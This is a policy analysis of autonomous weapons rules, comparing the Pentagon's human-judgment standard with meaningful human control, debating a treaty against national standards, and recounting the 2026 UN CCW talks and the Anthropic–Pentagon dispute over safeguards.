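The 2025 draft at the UN talks used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". It combines "control", the word that supporters of a treaty want, with "judgment", the word the United States prefers, and "context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary between situations. An earlier British defence ministry policy, quoted by the Australian Army website The Cove, similarly seeks meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Governments can accept such wording and still disagree about a particular weapon. One government may think it is enough for a commander to choose the area and the time, while another may think somebody must be able to call the weapon back.

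### Two attacks under both standards

Suppose a pilot watches a drone's video feed, sees a rocket launcher in a field and fires a missile at it. The missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target, so it needs no senior review. The judgment standard still applies, and the pilot easily meets it. The pilot also has meaningful control if the picture is clear and there is enough time to think.

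Suppose instead that software draws a red box around the launcher and gives the pilot two seconds to approve the shot. The weapon is still semi-autonomous. Supporters of meaningful human control would say that the pilot is just pressing a button. A strict reader of the directive might agree that this is not an appropriate level of judgment, but the exemption means that no senior official has to consider the question.

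In another case, an officer sends a loitering munition to attack any tank it finds in a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. This weapon is autonomous because the officer has chosen only a type of target. It needs both senior reviews because it searches for targets and isn't defending anything. The reviewers could decide that the officer exercises enough judgment by choosing a short flight over a square with no civilian traffic.

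The reviewers could also approve a much larger area. Scharre reads the 2023 directive as ruling out autonomous weapons with no limits on time and place, but those limits only have to match the commander's intent, and the directive sets no maximum. Its wording could allow a week-long hunt across a whole province if the reviewers were satisfied about the risk to everyone else there.

Whether the officer has meaningful human control depends on whose version of the standard one uses. Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on targeting people might not apply because the munition looks for vehicles, even though it would kill their crews. Some supporters of the standard might accept the attack if the search is limited to a small, empty square, especially if the officer can watch the flight and call it off. If the enemy then jams the link, and refugees drive into the square on tractors an hour after launch,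 the officer's decision was still reasonable when he made it. That may be enough for the Pentagon, but not for anyone who thinks control has to last until the munition strikes.

### Software that suggests targets

Suppose an officer works at a headquarters where software combines drone video, intercepted calls and satellite images to produce a list of 200 buildings, ranked by how likely they are to contain enemy equipment. The officer approves some of the buildings, and aircraft bomb those.

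The directive applies only to weapon systems. If lawyers class the software as a separate planning tool, it needs no senior review. The bombs don't need one either, because the officer selected every target. The classification is open to argument. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions functions such as pointing out possible targets to operators, so the same software would probably be covered if engineers built it into a weapon. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI should apply either way, and they also call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

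The officer seems to have more control than the one who launched the munition, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, can make that control almost worthless. Suppose the officer checks the first 20 buildings carefully and finds the software right every time. By the hundredth, with another list due in an hour, he may look only at the score. If a building has become a clinic since the last satellite picture, he would then miss what a proper check would reveal. To judge whether his control was meaningful, one would need to know how long he spent on each building, what evidence he saw and how often he said no. The directive has rules that could help, such as those requiring clear displays and training in a system's limitations, but they apply to weapon systems.

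The American campaign in Iran in 2026 is the obvious real case, though NOTUS gives only a secondhand account of AI's role. It repeats reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. American forces also struck a girls' school by mistake. The school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not report that AI put the school on a target list, or that an officer approved the strike because software had suggested it. Officers working without AI could make the same mistake with old data, so the strike is not good evidence of automation bias.

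CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by whether it selects and engages targets, and software that assigns targets to drones and decides when to strike does both. This reading is sensible, but the proposed definition would not cover the officer's list because it still requires the software to act without further human intervention.

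The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", whether or not the software counts as a weapon. But according to NOTUS, the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve, so it would extend the Pentagon's standard to more software without making it clearer.

### Anthropic and the next directive

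On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to make its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions.

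The directive would not have given Anthropic the limit it wanted. It allows autonomous weapons after review, so if officials approved one that ran on Claude, "any lawful use" would cover it. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive or waive the review without asking a supplier, whereas changing a contract clause normally requires both sides' consent.

No such weapon seems to have been planned. Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of large language models in autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon was not using them for this or talking about doing so. The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about who should decide on future uses. If the Pentagon wanted a model only to suggest targets, the directive's senior review might not apply.

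The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, supports the Pentagon's position on suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. It also requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year.

The memorandum gives mixed signals about what the update should contain. It criticizes earlier administrations for slowing AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy", which suggests a lighter review. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, which is close to what supporters of meaningful human control ask for. It does not mention the judgment standard. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable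 weapons, but he thought Congress should protect the human role in law. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if it does not.

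The plan that Vincent describes doesn't change who has to approve an autonomous weapon, and many of the drones may be remotely controlled anyway. The 2023 directive already binds combatant commands, which may not turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without the senior review. But the new command's mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, so it will probably give the reviewers more work and more reasons to ask for waivers.

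## A treaty, a moratorium or national rules

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it at any time. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty that would bind every country that joined. Anderson and Waxman expected such a treaty to fail, and thought the United States should develop its own standards and persuade other countries to adopt similar ones. Much of their argument would hold even if autonomous weapons were as bad as the critics feared, because it concerns what governments can agree on and comply with.

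### Where a ban would draw the line

In their Hoover essay, Anderson and Waxman imagine a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first it only points out enemy weapons, and a soldier decides whether to fire. In the next version the robot fires unless the soldier stops it. A later version fires on its own and asks permission only when the expected harm to bystanders exceeds a set limit. The human role shrinks a little with each upgrade, and it can also shrink without one if the soldier has too little time or training to use his veto. Anderson and Waxman thought that an autonomous weapon was easy to define in the abstract but that states would never agree on which actual weapons a treaty prohibited.

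Malinowski replied in the post that Anderson and Waxman published on 5 December 2012. He accepted that the technology would probably advance step by step, but was sure that armies understood the difference between a person making life-or-death decisions and a machine making them. The demand to keep a "man in the loop" is based on that difference. It would permit the first version of the scouting robot and prohibit the other two, which seems clear enough. It works less well for the way soldiers use the robot, since a soldier who approves every shot within two seconds is technically in the loop. Other countries would also find it hard to check compliance, because all three versions could be the same machine running different software.

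Anderson and Waxman also pointed out that the technology inside autonomous weapons is basically the same as in many civilian machines. They thought this made it unworkable to ban *development*, as Human Rights Watch wanted, because nobody could say when an engineer had started work on a prohibited weapon. Malinowski answered that states had banned blinding lasers, which also rely on technology with acceptable civilian uses.

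States agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in war, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined the ban. It shows that states can ban a weapon even when its technology has other uses. But the protocol forbids using and transferring the weapons and does not mention developing them, so it is a precedent for a narrower ban than the one Human Rights Watch proposed. It also covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. These are separate devices that an army can do without, whereas a software update might add autonomy to a drone the army already owns.

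### Who would join and who would comply

Anderson and Waxman predicted that a treaty would win wide but superficial support, with little from the states most likely to build the weapons. They also expected cheating. A robot that shoots at anyone firing a gun, with no regard for bystanders, is much easier to build than one that follows the law, so less scrupulous states would build autonomous weapons first.

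Anderson and Waxman cited Syria as an example of a treaty failing to restrain the worst governments. They wrote that the Chemical Weapons Convention had not kept Assad from acquiring chemical weapons, and that American threats were more likely to stop him from using them. Syria was an odd example because it had not yet joined the convention. It joined in 2013, under threat of American strikes after a chemical attack near Damascus, and gave up the stockpile it declared, but later used chemical weapons again. Anderson and Waxman were right that the treaty needed force behind it. They had also acknowledged, however, that international law gave other states legitimate grounds to act, and in Syria it gave inspectors rules to enforce.

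Malinowski used one of their own scenarios against them. They had warned that the United States might face an effective autonomous weapon that it considered illegal and so would not deploy. Malinowski called this the classic argument for proposing a ban, since a country that will give up a weapon anyway gains if its rivals have to give it up too. The argument is sound if the rivals comply. If they sign and cheat, the United States is no worse off on the battlefield than it would be without a treaty, provided that the treaty bans only weapons it would never have used. Human Rights Watch proposed a much broader ban.

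### National standards

Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to work out its own principles for designing and using autonomous weapons, apply them in its weapons reviews, and then discuss them with other countries. The principles would start from distinction and proportionality. Engineers, lawyers and commanders would have to settle practical questions, such as how certain a machine's identification of a soldier must be before it fires, much as they already do when they write rules of engagement. The Pentagon would also have to be less secretive, since other countries can't adopt standards they haven't seen.

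These standards need not be legally binding. Anderson and Waxman hoped the standards would become widely shared expectations, which would help allies fight together and damage adversaries politically if they built or sold weapons that violated them. They developed the legal side in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), a journal article they wrote with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department.

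They were less hostile to a treaty that regulated the weapons without banning them. But they thought it was too early for one, because detailed rules would soon be out of date and rules general enough to last might be too vague to be worth putting in a treaty.

Malinowski said he admired Anderson and Waxman's idealism but doubted that Russian and Chinese generals would be eager to compare notes with NATO on how to build the law into their robots. Anderson and Waxman could reply that standards shared only among allies would still be useful. They would be, but they would leave out the states the two were most worried about. A government that would break a treaty it had signed has even less reason to follow another country's voluntary standards.

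### Heyns's moratorium

In 2013 Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings, proposed something between a ban and national rules. Each state would declare its own moratorium on certain aspects of "lethal autonomous robotics", and a high-level panel would work out a policy for the international community.

Anderson and Waxman answered Heyns on Lawfare the following week. They thought he had presented the other side's arguments better than most supporters of a ban did, and they agreed that states should regulate the weapons. But they strongly opposed giving the UN's human rights commissioner a leading role, because the states building the weapons would take the existing law of armed conflict more seriously than rules from a human rights body. They also thought a moratorium had many of the same problems as a ban. It would have to define when a highly automated weapon became autonomous, it would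 attract the states with the least invested in the technology, and the most worrying actors would defect.

Definition is a less serious problem for a national moratorium than for a treaty, because a government that declares its own pause can decide what the pause covers, and change it later, without persuading anyone else. A pause also doesn't permanently rule out better weapons. The stronger objection is that other countries could defect, but this applies equally to the national standards that Anderson and Waxman preferred.

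### Consensus in Geneva

The two sides' predictions have long been tested in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. The CCW is a general agreement, and states have so far added five protocols on particular weapons, including the one on blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that join it.

The members decide by consensus, so one state can block anything, including the agenda. In November 2024, Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure unless the others restricted the role of observers, so the members had to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

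A government that dislikes a protocol has reasons to block it, even though in theory it could let the others adopt it and stay out. If most of the world bans a weapon, the weapon becomes harder to sell and to use alongside allies. Anderson and Waxman hoped voluntary standards would create the same kind of pressure.

The members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal Group of Governmental Experts has met since 2017. Evans covered its first meetings for Lawfare in 2018, when 22 states supported a ban, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council. France and Germany had proposed a non-binding political declaration. The United States and Russia opposed negotiating a treaty. China said in April 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully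 autonomous weapons. It did not propose to ban their development, and it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

Lawfare covered the talks again in 2019, when the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. One of them, which did not require any member to give up a weapon, was that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.

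### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Many supporters of a treaty have since stopped asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons. The ICRC proposes to prohibit those whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Under this scheme, a military could probably keep its missile defences and Wittes's submarine hunter, with limits on where and for how long they operate.

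The change also makes it less important to define autonomy exactly. A state that loses the argument over a borderline weapon has to scrap it under a total ban, but may only have to limit its use under the ICRC's approach. Someone would still have to decide how much unpredictability is too much, and a weapon that targets pickup trucks will kill whoever is inside them. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit weapons that target people "by design or in practice". That wording might cover weapons that target pickup trucks, but it might also cover those that target tanks.

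The United States has used similar language for a more modest idea. Its 2024 submission to the UN cited draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures" that it had proposed with several other states. The articles were based on existing law, which the United States said already provides the framework for autonomous weapons. Both sides can therefore say that some weapons should be prohibited while disagreeing about whether the law needs any new prohibitions.

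The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of the report's contents. The report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon is close to the Pentagon's definition, and it excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. Under the report, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and operating time, and be able to stop them where feasible. The ICRC complained that the group had only confirmed general principles of existing law and had not agreed on the content of any prohibition or restriction.

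### The November 2026 conference

The CCW holds a review conference every five years. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposals for what the expert group should do next. The table compares the proposals with the final decision, based on the official papers as 日本時事新聞 reports them.

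| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
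| Final decision | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

The American paper argued that states could put a non-binding text into practice without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It added that careful use of autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Anderson and Waxman had made nearly the same case in 2013.

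Most European Union members that took a public position favoured binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, lists France, Germany and Italy among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not join them.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then changed. Løvold supports a treaty, but his account is detailed, and news agencies confirm its main points. A clear majority backed the plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key words were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed text. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", but hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft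 still said that the group would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three both had been removed, and the group would "elaborate" an instrument instead.

The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Its replacement, "elaborate", was already in the group's 2021 mandate, which told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). The 2023 mandate asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), and now the group is to write the instrument itself. The talks are moving forward, but each step takes two or three years and none has yet committed anyone to a treaty.

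The group must also recommend whether the members should adopt its text as a binding protocol. This also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a favourable recommendation. Løvold concludes that the two countries got what they had sought. This slightly overstates the result for the United States, which kept its veto but did not get the explicitly non-binding text or the five years to work on it that it had asked for.

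The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it positively or negatively. The expert group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the CCW's members will hold their annual meeting on 10–12 November.

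### How many states want a treaty

Estimates of support range from about 40 to more than 160 states, mostly because they count different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts governments willing to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. Their number rose from 42 in September 2025 to over 70 a year later. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* halfway through the November conference.

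Edwards reports that the coalition's worldwide tally is 130 states in favour, with about a dozen opposed. The tally must include some states outside the CCW, which has fewer than 130 members. In the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states voted on 29 October for a resolution urging CCW members to move towards negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among nine that abstained. The figure of 98 is probably a better guide to support within the CCW, because states can vote for that resolution without promising to sign a treaty.

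### What the talks have tested

Anderson and Waxman correctly predicted that some of the states that matter most would resist a treaty, but they did not foresee how far support would spread among countries with large arms industries. France and Germany, for example, wanted only a political declaration in 2017 but now want binding rules. American opposition is weaker evidence for their prediction than it seems, because they advised the United States to oppose a treaty and it has done so for many of the reasons they gave.

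Anderson and Waxman's prediction about definitions has been less accurate. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that states still had basic disagreements about which weapons they were discussing. By December 2025 the expert group had provisionally agreed on a description, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and the 2026 conference endorsed the group's later report. The exclusion for attacks in which people choose the specific target and timing is also fairly close to Malinowski's line. But Anderson and Waxman had always said that defining the weapons in the abstract was the easy part. States still have not agreed on which weapons to prohibit, and no court or inspector has had to apply the description to a real weapon.

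The expert group's report also supports Anderson and Waxman's warning that rules broad enough to win agreement might have little substance. But the report's limits on time, area and types of target resemble the Pentagon's own rules, and Russia accepted them. Anderson and Waxman hoped for roughly this kind of shared expectation, though it came out of talks in which most states wanted a treaty, and there is no sign yet that it has changed how Russia designs its weapons.

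Malinowski's doubts about voluntary restraint have mostly proved justified. In 2023 the United States published a non-binding declaration on military AI that drew on Pentagon policies. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. His belief that a ban was possible remains unproven, at least within the CCW, where Russia alone could have blocked one.

Nobody has tested whether states would comply with a ban. Supporters could negotiate one outside the CCW without Russian or American consent, as Løvold urges. Campaigners did this with anti-personnel mines. The resulting 1997 treaty has more than 160 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia.
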